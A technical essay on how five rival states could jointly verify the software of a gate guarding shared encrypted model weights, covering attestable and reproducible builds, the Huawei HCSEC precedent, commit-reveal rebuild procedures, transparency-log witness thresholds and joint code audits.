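Hugenroth and colleagues tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud with eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the compiler Clang and five Debian packages that weren't reproducible. None needed changes to its source code. Starting the protected environment added about 42 seconds per build, which a company could avoid by keeping some environments ready. The table gives the build times without that delay.

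| Configuration | All eleven projects | Clang alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server with a sandbox | 1 h 22 min | 54 min |
| Attestable build, standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 63 min |
| Attestable build, hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min (+62%) | 79 min |

These costs are small for the gate, which the members would rebuild only occasionally. The important difference is whom they have to trust.

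| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| Work for developers | Remove every cause of variation, and keep doing so | Usually change fewer than ten lines of configuration |
| How to check a program | Repeat the build | Check a signature and several hashes |
| Source code | Rebuilders need a copy | Can stay private |
| Whom to trust | At least one rebuilder | The chip maker |
| Tampered compiler | Missed if every rebuilder uses it | Missed |

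Hugenroth and colleagues used a formal verification tool to show that their protocol resists several kinds of tampering, but the proof assumes the hardware is trustworthy. The physical attacks published later in 2025 make that a poor assumption if A hosts the build, because A might extract a signing key and certify a program the machine never built.

A verifier also has to know that the starting image is genuine. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) solves this by making the image reproducible, using tools bootstrapped from source, so that C could calculate the expected measurement. The system doesn't yet have the inner sandbox, so its records are less protected from a malicious build script. The paper excludes invasive physical attacks and doesn't try to prove that the compiler is correct. Replacing the hardware's signature with a cryptographic proof, as in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts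 with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026), would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but verifiers would still have to trust the compiler.

Reproducible and attestable builds can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on attestable machines from three chip makers. If all three produce the same program, a user is safe as long as one of the chip makers is honest, and doesn't need to know which. The gate's members could use this as an extra check, but they can already rebuild the gate themselves.

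Attestable builds would be more useful for the closed firmware beneath the gate, because inspectors who read its source code under escrow wouldn't have to compile it themselves. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder publishes a signed record linking the hash of the private source code to the measurement of the finished program, without giving the verifier the code or the program. The builder program must be reproducible from open source or available for anyone to examine. The inspectors could compare the hash in the record with the hash of the code they read. The build should run on another manufacturer's processors, in a room that neither A nor B controls, because otherwise B's company would be certifying its own firmware.

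## Independent national rebuilds and what to do when they differ

The closest precedent for states rebuilding each other's software is a British centre that examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The centre took about nine years to match eight product builds to their source code. The laboratory's gate is a much smaller program and should be easier to match. But Britain only had to satisfy itself. The laboratory's members also have to decide whom to believe when five governments build the same program and get different results.

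### The Huawei evaluation centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. The government wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment in British phone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* states that the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019.

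A board set up in 2014 oversaw HCSEC. By 2018 its chair was the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The NCSC approved the list of products to examine, and Ernst & Young audited HCSEC's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. The auditors found only minor lapses. In 2019, for example, Huawei saw three reports before it should have and was late with 8 of the 57 software and hardware deliveries HCSEC had requested.

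The centre aimed for "binary equivalence", which meant showing that the source code its engineers read produced the programs running in British networks. A program built from that source could differ from the deployed one if someone could explain the differences. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei had sent only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei didn't commit to providing all the code until December 2016. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, every package Huawei redelivered in 2017 contained more than the old one, which meant the centre's engineers had spent years reading incomplete source code.

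Having all the code wasn't enough either. In 2017 Huawei analysed four products from different parts of the company and found that it couldn't repeat the build process for any of them. After a lot of work on all sides, engineers fixed the process for one, a broadband product, but no British operator could install that version because it wasn't compatible with the rest of their networks. At the end of 2018 the centre still hadn't finished checking the other three.

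The board's *Annual Report 2019* blamed Huawei's build process. The build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and several copies of the same tools. Some tools were long out of support, and some gave different output each time. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings. The board now questioned whether further matching was worthwhile, and the centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei should redesign the build process from scratch. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them.

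Matching the programs would not have made them safe, because an exact rebuild reproduces the original's flaws. One version of Huawei's 4G base-station software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

By September 2020 the centre had verified eight product builds. Huawei engineers explain the method in *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues). They gave the auditors a virtual machine with the source code and build tools, and written explanations of any remaining differences. During the build, Huawei's software intercepted requests for changeable information, such as the time, and returned fixed values. For one system, built for two platforms,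 the share of identical files rose from 32% on one platform and 0% on the other to 100% on both. Two larger systems reached at least 99.7%, and the engineers explained why the remaining seven files differed.

This method would require too much trust for use in the laboratory. Huawei supplied the virtual machine and the intercepting software, either of which could have altered the program, and it also wrote the explanations. The auditors could switch off individual interceptions to see what each one did, but C would do better to assemble its own build environment and require an exact match.

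The NCSC still considered the matches a "bespoke project" and doubted that Huawei could keep producing them. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official versions of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The board's *Annual Report 2021* covers only 2020, so it cannot show whether Huawei kept that promise. It also reports eight builds, but it is unclear whether these were the same eight.

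### Sanctions by a third country

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed foreign companies. It later added Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre. The listing delayed some of the tools and equipment the centre needed. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that wasn't on the list, although Huawei still owned it indirectly.

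The move couldn't solve a larger problem, which was that Huawei had begun replacing American components in its products. The centre expected to need more hardware analysis to be equally confident in the new versions. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei using American technology. The NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products, and in July it advised operators to stop buying them. The government announced that Huawei's equipment would be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. A third country had changed which parts Huawei could buy, which made what the centre had learned about the old products less useful for the new ones. The NCSC could therefore change its advice without finding a backdoor.

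B could do similar damage to the laboratory by restricting exports of chips or software that the other states need for their rebuilds. The treaty should exempt verification equipment from export controls, and each state should keep spare machines and its own copies of the build tools.

### One buyer and one supplier

The British case is encouraging in that the centre's staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018 alone, even though Huawei owned the centre. The board, including Huawei's representatives, unanimously approved that year's findings. Ownership still caused friction in 2020, when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose products and the board had to insist that this choice belonged to the NCSC alone.

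Britain was one customer inspecting one supplier, and it could stop buying if the results were unsatisfactory. In the laboratory, any member might be cheating, including one that reports a mismatch. C might have to convince governments that would rather not believe it, so it needs evidence they can check themselves.

The laboratory also has some advantages. Huawei's systems contained millions of lines of code, and its engineers had to make them reproducible years after writing them. The gate can be far smaller, and the members can refuse to approve even its first version until all five can rebuild it. Each member should take the source code directly from the shared repository, so that no member can send the others an incomplete copy.

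### A rebuild procedure for five states

Volunteers already run rebuilds like this for Bitcoin Core, the most widely used software for running the Bitcoin network. They compile each release from the same source code using Guix and post signed hashes in Bitcoin Core's shared repository. The project's instructions called for three matching builds before the next stage of a release until a developer, glozow, raised the number to six. One person can do a rebuild on an ordinary computer. Kaburu wrote the *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* after rebuilding version 31.0 on Fedora Linux.

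Bitcoin Core's *release process* lets builders compare their results with other people's before posting their own. A lazy builder could therefore copy a hash without building anything. With only five rebuilders, the laboratory should prevent this by making each state commit to its result before it sees any others:

1. **Freeze the inputs.** The members sign a list of hashes covering the source code, libraries, tools, settings and build instructions. The list also fixes the build date.
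2. **Build separately.** Each state builds the gate twice, on two of its own machines without a network connection. If its two results differ, it finds out why before reporting anything.
3. **Commit.** Each state publishes a commitment, which fixes its answer without revealing it.
4. **Reveal.** Once all five have committed, or a deadline has passed, each state publishes its result and the random number it used in the commitment.
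5. **Compare.** Everyone checks the commitments and compares the five results.

The commitment is:

commitment = H(state's name || release number || hash of the program || random number)

C can't change its answer after seeing the others, because it would need to find different values that give the same commitment. The random number stops D from using its own result to test whether C got the same one. Without the state's name, E could copy C's commitment, wait for C to reveal its values and then repeat them. A must also keep its compiled program private until the reveal, or the other states could hash A's copy instead of rebuilding the program. A state that commits but never reveals counts as not having matched.

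### Investigating a mismatch

If C gets a different hash from the other four, C's build may still be the correct one. With the xz backdoor, the state whose hash differed could have been the only one with a clean program.

When rebuilds differ, an innocent cause is still more likely. According to the documentation for rebuilderd, which automatically rebuilds Linux packages, a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an inconsistent build process than from an attack. During tests of Bitcoin Core 22.0, one experienced builder's result differed because they did a signing step too early.

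All five states should first save complete images of their build machines, because the evidence may be hard to recreate. In the mailing-list thread *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026), one developer noted that if a package later stops being reproducible, users can no longer prove to an auditor that it once matched. C then repeats its build. According to ArchWiki, rebuilderd by default retries after 24 hours, then after another 48 and another 72, with no limit on the number of retries. The laboratory can't wait that long, so C should retry immediately and stop after a few attempts.

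If the mismatch remains, C and D exchange their compiled programs and run diffoscope, a tool that unpacks files and shows where their contents differ. Sometimes this is enough, for example if the only difference is a date. But diffoscope may show a difference without showing its cause. Gevers acknowledges that for some Debian packages it shows only a changed identifier, because the build has already removed the part that caused the change.

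Comparing intermediate files can help C and D find the step where their builds diverged. Shi and colleagues' software records the hash of every file that enters or leaves each build step. If C and D gave the compiler the same source file but got different output, the difference arose in that step, and they can ignore the earlier steps.

C and D can also swap build environments. Each runs the other's saved image on its own machine and compares the hash of the resulting build with the two original hashes.

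| What happens after the swap | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Each image gives the same hash as before, on either machine | Tools or settings inside the images |
| Each machine gives the same hash as before, with either image | The processor, or software beneath the image |
| Both states now get the same hash | A mistake in one of the original builds, or an image that isn't the one its owner used |
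| The hash changes from one run to the next | Randomness or timing in the build |

If the images cause the difference, the states can narrow down the source by replacing half of the differing components at a time. If a single component is the cause, six builds are enough to find it among 64.

Engineers from at least two states that don't usually side with each other should then classify the cause. The 14-day limit below is only an example.

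| Finding | Standard of proof | Decision | What runs meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Removing the cause makes the hashes match | Correct the faulty build. If the source or instructions change, all five states start again | The old version |
| Hostile | A program contains code that changes what the gate does and that nobody can trace to the approved source | Reject that program, and check earlier releases made with the same tools | The old version if it passes a clean rebuild. Otherwise the gate stays closed |
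| Unexplained | Nobody has found the cause after 14 days | Withhold the update if a second state can reproduce C's result from the frozen inputs. Otherwise accept the four matches | The old version, or a closed gate if that version has a serious known flaw |

The test for a harmless cause is deliberately stricter than Huawei's, since a plausible explanation isn't enough to pass. Unlike Debian, the laboratory shouldn't allow any exceptions for the gate, because an attacker could use one to hide a change.

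A hostile finding doesn't necessarily mean A cheated. If the unexplained code appears only in C's program, somebody may have broken into C's build machine. C can rebuild on a clean machine, and the update can go ahead if the new result matches. The members can reject the program without first identifying the attacker.

### How many matches to require

With the experimental tool repro-threshold, Linux users can already choose how many of their trusted rebuilders must confirm a package before it is installed. In *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, kpcyrd (2025) gives the rule as "at least X of my N trusted rebuilders". The rule protects users only if dishonest rebuilders are too few to reach the threshold together. Users can also list packages to trust without confirmation, since some important ones, such as the Linux kernel, aren't yet reproducible.

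Suppose five states each rebuild an honest release, and each rebuild has a 5% chance of accidentally failing to match, independently of the others. The chance that all five match is 0.95^5, or 77.4%. The chance that exactly four match is 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4, or 20.4%. Requiring all five to match therefore causes a false alarm 22.6% of the time, while requiring at least four causes one 2.3% of the time.

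| Matches required | False alarms per release | With one release a month | States that must wrongly confirm an altered program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 22.6% | Nearly three a year | 5 |
| Four of five | 2.3% | One about every four years | 4 |
| Three of five | 0.1% | One about every 70 years | 3 |

Retrying helps if the failures are random. If a second attempt also has a 5% chance of failing, only 0.25% of rebuilds fail twice, and the false-alarm rate for unanimity falls to 1.2%. Retrying doesn't help if the cause is a wrong setting, because the second attempt would fail in the same way.

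Real failures may not be independent between states either. The few Debian packages that rebuilders can't reproduce often have a fault in the package itself, which could affect every rebuilder. If the gate had such a fault, all five states might get different hashes, and lowering the threshold to four wouldn't help.

Requiring all five states' rebuilds to match is safer against a backdoor, because one honest and competent state can stop it. But it also gives every state a veto over updates, which the treaty's four-of-five voting rule deliberately avoids. If only four must match, two states have to report mismatches to block an update, and two states can already block one by refusing to sign.

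Requiring four of five builds to match is the better rule if the other states still consider a lone objector's evidence. C can send them its saved image and the frozen list of inputs. If C has found a real difference between the source code and the official program, any of them can confirm it, and the update should then stop even if four states originally reported a match. This protects the members from an error that four of them share, as long as one of the four is willing to look at C's evidence.

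### Invented mismatches

Suppose B is secretly exploiting a flaw in version 3 and wants to delay version 4. To fake a mismatch, B would have to commit to a false hash before the reveal. If it commits to a random number, it can't later produce a program with that hash. It could instead deliberately build with the wrong date, which would give it a program to show, but a comparison with diffoscope would soon reveal the wrong date.

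The members could give an objector two days to hand over its program and saved image, and to repeat the build in front of witnesses from two other states. If it couldn't, the objection would lapse. An early proposal in Reproducible Builds' *User policies* was that a builder who can't reproduce its own result should probably lose its trusted status. Suspending the laboratory only after repeated failures would be fairer, since one failure might be an accident.

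B could do better by planting a real cause of variation in the source code, such as a routine that behaves differently on a processor only B uses. This could delay the update until the members found and removed the routine. The members should test release candidates on each state's machines well before the formal rebuild. B might still gain a few days, which could be enough to exploit the flaw once.

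### Matches without a rebuild

E may be tempted to report a match without building anything. Commitments stop it from copying a published hash, but A could privately send it the matching hash. A would like E to use it, because a state that relies on A's hash won't notice if A has altered the program.

To check that E can build the gate, the other states could give E a random number to insert into a test copy of the source code. E would have a few hours to compile the copy and report its hash, which C could check by compiling the same copy. Each state would get a different number, so E couldn't reuse another state's answer. The test wouldn't rule out A doing the build on E's behalf, so occasional visits by witnesses from C or D would also be useful.

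### Pooled rebuilding for small states

If C, D and E share one team that reports a match for all three, A needs to corrupt only that team to get four matches. The members could count the shared team as one rebuilder, leaving three results. They shouldn't then accept any two of the three, because A and B could approve an altered program by themselves. A safer rule would require a match from the shared team and from either A or B. If each rebuild has a 5% chance of accidentally failing to match, this rule gives a false alarm 5.2% of the time, more than twice the rate for requiring four matches from five separate rebuilders. A would also still need to corrupt only the shared team.

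C, D and E would do better to share specialists but run their builds separately. Once the instructions work, a rebuild needs little more than a suitable computer and somebody who can follow them. Each of the three could run the build in its own country, sign the result with its own key, and call in a joint team of specialists only to investigate a mismatch. The joint team couldn't secretly change the instructions, because all five states approve them when they freeze the inputs.

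Separate sites also make the rebuilds less fragile. HCSEC's staff could do their main work only inside its secure building, and during the pandemic its product evaluations fell from 42 in 2019 to 24 in 2020. If the building in D has to close, C and E can still rebuild the gate and, with A and B, provide the four matches that an update needs.

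## Transparency logs and proof that everyone sees the same version

Even if all five states rebuild version 4 and get the same hash, A could show them servers that run it while a hidden server runs a second program, also labelled version 4, which opens for a single signature. The second program has four valid signatures. A and B signed it deliberately, a thief signed it with a key stolen from D, and an official in E signed it thinking it was a test build. If the key servers accept any program with four valid signatures, to save small states from entering new reference values after every update, the second program can collect enough shares to decrypt the weights.

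Checking signatures wouldn't expose the second program, because a valid signature doesn't show what else somebody has signed with the same key. D could review every signature it has a record of making and still miss the one the thief made with D's key.

A transparency log makes the second program visible, provided the key servers release the key only to programs whose hashes are in the log. A then has to log the program or do without the key. If A logs it, D can find a signature it never made, and C can find two programs called version 4.

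### A log with four entries

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the Merkle tree behind a transparency log. The tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains.

We can build a small tree with the toy hash from the earlier examples, which keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the log has entries for versions 1 to 4 of the gate, with hashes 14, 35, 58 and 46.

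| Combined hashes | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Versions 1 and 2 | 1435 → 77 |
| Versions 3 and 4 | 5846 → 26 |
| Both pairs (the root) | 7726 → 63 |

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed statement is called a tree head.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. C knows that version 3 has the hash 58, and the operator sends it two more numbers, 46 and 77. C combines 58 with 46 to get 26, then 77 with 26 to get 63. This matches the signed root, so C knows that version 3 is in the log without downloading the other entries.

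A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose C kept the root, 95 (7758 → 95), from when the log had three entries. The operator sends 77, 58 and 46. C combines 77 with 58 and gets the old root, 95. C then combines 58 with 46 to get 26, and 77 with 26 to get the new root, 63. The same 77 and 58 went into both roots, so the first three entries haven't changed.

If A had secretly changed version 2's hash from 35 to 36, the first pair would give 78 instead of 77, and the new root would be 66. A couldn't then produce a valid proof, because 77 would fail C's check against the new root and 78 would fail the check against the old one. With a real hash function, finding other numbers that pass both checks is infeasible.

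Proofs stay short because each extra hash doubles the number of entries that an inclusion proof can cover. For a log with a million entries, an inclusion proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash, according to Laurie and colleagues. They also add one prefix to entries and another to combined hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off one as the other.

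The gate hardly needs such short proofs. If the members updated it every month for 50 years, the log would have 600 entries, and a complete list of hashes would take up about 19 kilobytes, so every state could keep a copy. Short proofs would be more useful if the members also logged every release request and attestation report.

### Two histories

If A operates the log, it can give everybody valid proofs and still deceive them. A builds two trees that start with the same three entries. One adds the approved version 4 and has root 63, while the other adds the second program, with hash 47, and has root 64. A shows the first tree to C and the second to the key servers. Both trees extend the old tree, whose root is 95, so every inclusion and consistency proof passes. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that such a split view can get around their checks, and conclude that users have to treat each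 log as a trusted third party.

Witnesses remove most of the need for that trust. A witness stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Once D's witness has signed the tree with root 63, it will not sign the tree with root 64, because no valid proof connects them.

According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness can confirm that a log is append-only, but confirming that everyone sees the same log takes several. If D and E each relied on only their own witness, A could show one tree to D's witness and a different tree to E's. Witnesses don't check the contents of entries, so one witness can serve many unrelated logs.

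### How many witnesses must sign

Suppose there are n witnesses, and a tree head is valid only if q of them have signed it. Two conflicting tree heads need 2q signatures between them. If every witness signed only one, there would be at most n signatures. The remaining signatures must come from witnesses that signed both:

witnesses that signed both ≥ 2q − n

An honest witness never signs both, so this is also the number of dishonest witnesses that A needs.

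| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

If three signatures are enough, A can create a split view with only its own witness. B and C sign one tree, D and E sign the other, and A signs both. If four are required, A also needs B and one of the other three states to sign both trees. The members should therefore require four.

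Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. On the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source transparency log project, Möller calculated that a log must require signatures from more than two-thirds of its witnesses if the honest ones are to prevent a split view and also keep the log running without the others. With five witnesses, that again means four signatures. By this stricter standard the laboratory can tolerate only one dishonest witness, because A and B together could stop the log from accepting new entries, even though they couldn't create a split view.

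Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring signatures from 8 of 15 witness devices. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log would then need to compromise only one device, as the formula predicts (2 × 8 − 15 = 1), though he still considered the rule a reasonable starting point. The formula assumes that witnesses fail independently, but the easiest attack might be through the devices' software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one.

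Shared ownership creates a similar problem. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the three witnesses in the project's first production policy belong to separate companies with the same parent. Different people look after the 15 devices, but one team, TrustFabric, backs them all. Five rival governments would be more independent than either group, as long as they didn't all run the same witness software.

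### Refusing programs that aren't in the log

The key servers can enforce logging as follows:

1. The members sign a release and send the log its hash, its predicted measurements and their signatures.
2. The operator adds the entry and asks the five witnesses to sign the new tree head.
3. Once four witnesses have signed, the operator returns the inclusion proof, the tree head and the witnesses' signatures. Together these are a proof of logging.
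4. A stores the proof with the program. When the gate starts, it sends the proof to each key server with its attestation report.
5. Each key server checks the report and the proof, counts signatures from different witnesses, and compares the measured program with the logged one. It withholds its share if any check fails.

The key servers don't need to contact the log, so the gate can restart while the log is offline. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* similarly advises software publishers to keep the inclusion proof they receive when they upload an entry. A's machines could also check the proof before starting a program, but A controls those machines, so the checks abroad matter more.

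Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models inside trusted execution environments, already makes a similar comparison. Its *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) describes a program on the customer's side that fetches a log entry and connects only if the entry matches the attested measurement. Tinfoil was still working on reproducible builds at the time, so customers also had to trust the service that compiled its code.

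The program that checks log proofs can also have bugs. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a library that does this checking. When a user required proofs from several logs, the library could count one compromised log more than once. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes another tool that could accept a genuine log entry for something other than the program it was checking. Developers have fixed both flaws, but either one in the key servers could let an unlogged gate through, so the members should examine the checking code as carefully as the gate's.

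A proof of logging never expires, so version 3 would still have a valid proof after version 4 replaced it. The key servers need a separate rule against rollback.

### Who reads the log

An attacker with stolen keys can still add an entry to the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log's security benefits are greatly reduced if nobody monitors new entries. The company helped prepare a monitor that alerts software developers when somebody uses their identity to sign a release.

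Each state in the laboratory should run a monitor that downloads every entry and recalculates the root. D's monitor would compare each signature made with D's key against D's records. C's monitor would look for two programs with the same version number, or for a program that C's engineers had never rebuilt. The monitors must follow the same witness rule as the key servers. If the monitors and key servers relied on separate groups of witnesses, A could show each group a different tree.

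An alert may still come too late, because A could log the second program at night, start it immediately and copy the weights before anyone in D read the message. The key servers should therefore impose a waiting period, such as 72 hours. Sigsum's witnesses include the time in their signatures, so a key server could require four signatures, each at least 72 hours old. The members would need a shorter wait for urgent repairs.

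### When a witness goes offline

If D's witness fails, the other four can still approve new entries. If E's also fails, the log can't produce valid proofs for new releases, but the current gate keeps running and can restart with its existing proof. The members should not respond by dropping D's witness and requiring three signatures from the remaining four. Under that rule A and B could create a split view by themselves, because two sets of three signers can have as few as 2 × 3 − 4 = 2 witnesses in common.

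If D's witness loses its stored data, it can't check whether a new tree extends the last one it signed, so it might sign a conflicting tree without D intending it. D should therefore begin any repair by recovering the latest tree head from its own backup and comparing it with the other states' copies.

Permanently retiring a witness causes a different problem. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, mchack-work describes a security device with a proof signed by a witness that has since shut down. If the customer's checking program no longer recognises that witness, it will reject a genuine proof. Rudberg's solution for Sigsum is never to change a published policy. New witnesses go into a new policy with a new name, and old proofs remain valid under the old policy. A simpler option for the laboratory is for the operator to issue a new inclusion proof for the old program, using a tree head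 that the current witnesses have signed. This is possible because the log never deletes entries.

### Logs already in use

Certificate Transparency is the most established of the three systems below. Sigstore provides free tools for signing software, and its log is called Rekor. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop.

| System | What goes into the log | Who checks it |
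|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | Certificates that link websites to their public keys | Website owners and monitoring services, with some auditing by Chrome |
| Sigstore | Records of who signed a software package and which automated process built it | Package developers who run a monitor |
| Private Cloud Compute | Measurements of all code on the servers | Users' devices, and outside researchers who inspect the programs |

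Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates, and a dishonest one could help an attacker impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent this, but its logs have exposed misconduct. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the case that arose against the authority Symantec after people found several improper certificates in the logs.

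Browsers usually accept a certificate if two logs have signed a promise to add it, typically within 24 hours. None of the browsers for which Treitz found information checks that the logs actually add it, because checking would be slow and would reveal which sites a person visits. A dishonest log can therefore sign a promise and never add the certificate. An attacker can also choose which two logs to corrupt, so users depend on all but one of the seven or eight approved logs being honest. The laboratory's key servers don't have this privacy concern, and should accept only a completed inclusion proof.

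Sigstore has been slower to adopt witnesses. Its *Releases* show that version 2.0.1 of Rekor enabled them in November 2025. But Sigstore later decided to keep version 1 as the default for its public service because version 2 would break some existing programs, though developers can choose to use version 2.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is the closest of the three to the laboratory's design. A user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the public log can read it. Apple promises to publish each release's compiled software within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. It publishes only some of the source code. Ernst & Young, which also audited HCSEC's independence, examined Apple's controls over how it prepares the servers, and the results appear in Apple's *Management’s Report of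 Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026).

A 90-day delay may be acceptable for a service that handles many small requests, but A could copy the weights in far less time. The laboratory should log a program only after all five states have a copy or, for secret firmware, after their inspectors have had access to it.

### What gossip can't prove

Witnesses sign a tree head before anyone relies on it. With gossip, an alternative, readers compare tree heads afterwards. Five governments could do this in a daily phone call. If two of them had different roots for the same number of entries, they would know that the operator had lied.

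Treitz used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, to test whether such checks also identify everyone responsible without blaming anyone innocent. The table shows who must be honest for this to work.

| Design | Needed to identify a dishonest certificate authority | Can it identify a dishonest log? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency alone | Honest monitor and honest logs | No |
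| With Chrome's auditing | Honest monitor | Yes, with an honest monitor |
| With gossip to a monitor | Honest monitor and honest logs | Yes, with an honest monitor |

With Certificate Transparency alone, a dishonest certificate authority and a dishonest log operator can collude to hide a false certificate from the monitor. Chrome's auditing addresses this by having some users send Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter. Google can then check each certificate and the log's promise to include it.

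Gossip is weaker because users send only tree heads. In Treitz's counterexample, the log shows a user a valid certificate and proves that it is included, then shows the monitor a tree without it. The monitor correctly attributes the fault to the log, but it never receives the certificate, so it can't determine whether the authority did anything wrong.

If C and D compared only roots, they could prove that A had operated a dishonest log, but not that B had signed the second program. Each key server should therefore keep the complete log entry for every program it accepts, including the members' signatures, and send a copy to the other states. Chrome has to sample because it handles so many certificates, but the laboratory could check every program.

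A monitor can also find a problem and not report it. Treitz shows that signed receipts could expose this, because the monitor couldn't later deny having seen the evidence. If C, D and E shared a monitor, they could require it to sign a receipt for every entry.

*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) aims to address split views without outside witnesses, public bulletin boards or constant gossip. Its protocol uses people's existing contacts, for example in a messaging app. Each user signs the view they received and sends it, through the untrusted server, to their contacts and their contacts' contacts. If a user loses their keys, they meet one contact in person or use another secure channel, and other users accept the new key only after enough of that user's contacts have confirmed it.

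Kucherenko and colleagues prove that either all users end up with the same data or at least one honest user obtains public proof that the server cheated. They also prove that dishonest users can't frame an honest server. They say the protocol isn't ready for immediate use, partly because it assumes that everyone is always online and that the network of contacts never changes.

It would also suit the laboratory poorly because the proof allows at most one compromised user in each neighbourhood and assumes that this user's device still follows the protocol. All five states are in contact with one another, so A and B together would already exceed the limit, and either could run dishonest software. *Fortress* also spares its users frequent secure meetings, but governments with embassies can arrange those fairly easily.

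### Logging secret code

A log can cover code that its owner won't publish, because an entry needs only the code's hash. Sigsum is designed to store as little information about each entry as possible. B's chip maker could log its firmware without revealing its trade secrets. The key servers could then refuse any firmware that wasn't in the log.

A plain hash can still reveal a short or predictable file. If the only unknown in a settings file is how many signatures it requires, from one to five, anyone can hash all five versions and see which one matches. The owner should add a long random number to the file before hashing it and give that number only to the inspectors.

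Hash-only entries greatly reduce scrutiny. C's monitor would show that B's company had issued new firmware on Tuesday, but neither C nor outside researchers could tell whether the update fixed a small bug or added a backdoor.

C would have to rely on the few inspectors who could read the code under escrow. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* recommends that reviewers sign certificates identifying themselves and the exact component they reviewed. If the members logged these certificates too, the inspectors from C and D could confirm that they had read the same code. If someone later found a backdoor, the members would also know which inspectors had missed it.

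Publishing the code lets more people look for flaws, but a log entry shows only which version somebody issued. A log that covered xz would have recorded the backdoored archive just as it would any other release.

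## Joint audits of what the code does

If one state plants a flaw in the source code before the members approve it, every rebuild, attestation report and log entry will still match. The flaw could, for example, let the gate open when three states approve instead of four.

To find such a flaw, the members have to study what the code does. In a joint audit, engineers from several states examine the same version, question the programmers and sign one list of findings.

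### What the auditors examine

| Item | What the auditors ask | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Does it say what the treaty says? | It requires four-fifths of "active" members |
| Source code | Does it follow the specification? | It counts keys instead of states |
| Configuration | Are the settings the agreed ones? | Debugging mode is on |
| Cryptographic constants | Where did each number come from? | Nobody can explain how the designers chose it |
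| Key list | Does each key belong to the state named beside it? | A holds the key listed as E's |
| Test records | Did anyone test requests that the gate should refuse? | Every test used a valid request |

Mistakes in the specification are easy to miss because spotting them takes both legal and engineering knowledge. Suppose the treaty requires four of the five members to sign, and also lets the members suspend a state that breaks the rules. A programmer might write this as "four-fifths of active members, rounded down". With one state suspended, four-fifths of four is 3.2, so three signatures would be enough. A lawyer and an engineer should go through the specification together, clause by clause.

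The key list needs a different kind of check because a public key does not show who holds the matching private key. Each state should send an official to compare the key listed for it with its own.

### Counting one state twice

Suppose each state has a main signing key and a spare, in case it loses one. The gate's list then contains ten keys, each with its own identifier. The programmers know that a state might submit the same signature several times, so they write the count like this:

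1. For each valid signature, add the key's identifier to a list, unless it is already there.
2. Open the gate if the list contains at least four identifiers.

| Who signs | Identifiers counted | What the gate does | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 4 | Opens | Open |
| A, B and C | 3 | Stays closed | Stay closed |
| A twice with one key, B and C | 3 | Stays closed | Stay closed |
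| A with both keys, B and C | 4 | Opens | Stay closed |
| A and B, each with both keys | 4 | Opens | Stay closed |

The program counts keys instead of the states that the treaty requires it to count. To correct this error, the programmers need to list the state that owns each key instead of the key's identifier.

Ten keys can sign in 1,024 combinations, and the gate wrongly opens for 200 of them. A computer could test every combination in a moment, but testers who thought only of the cases in the first three rows would find nothing wrong.

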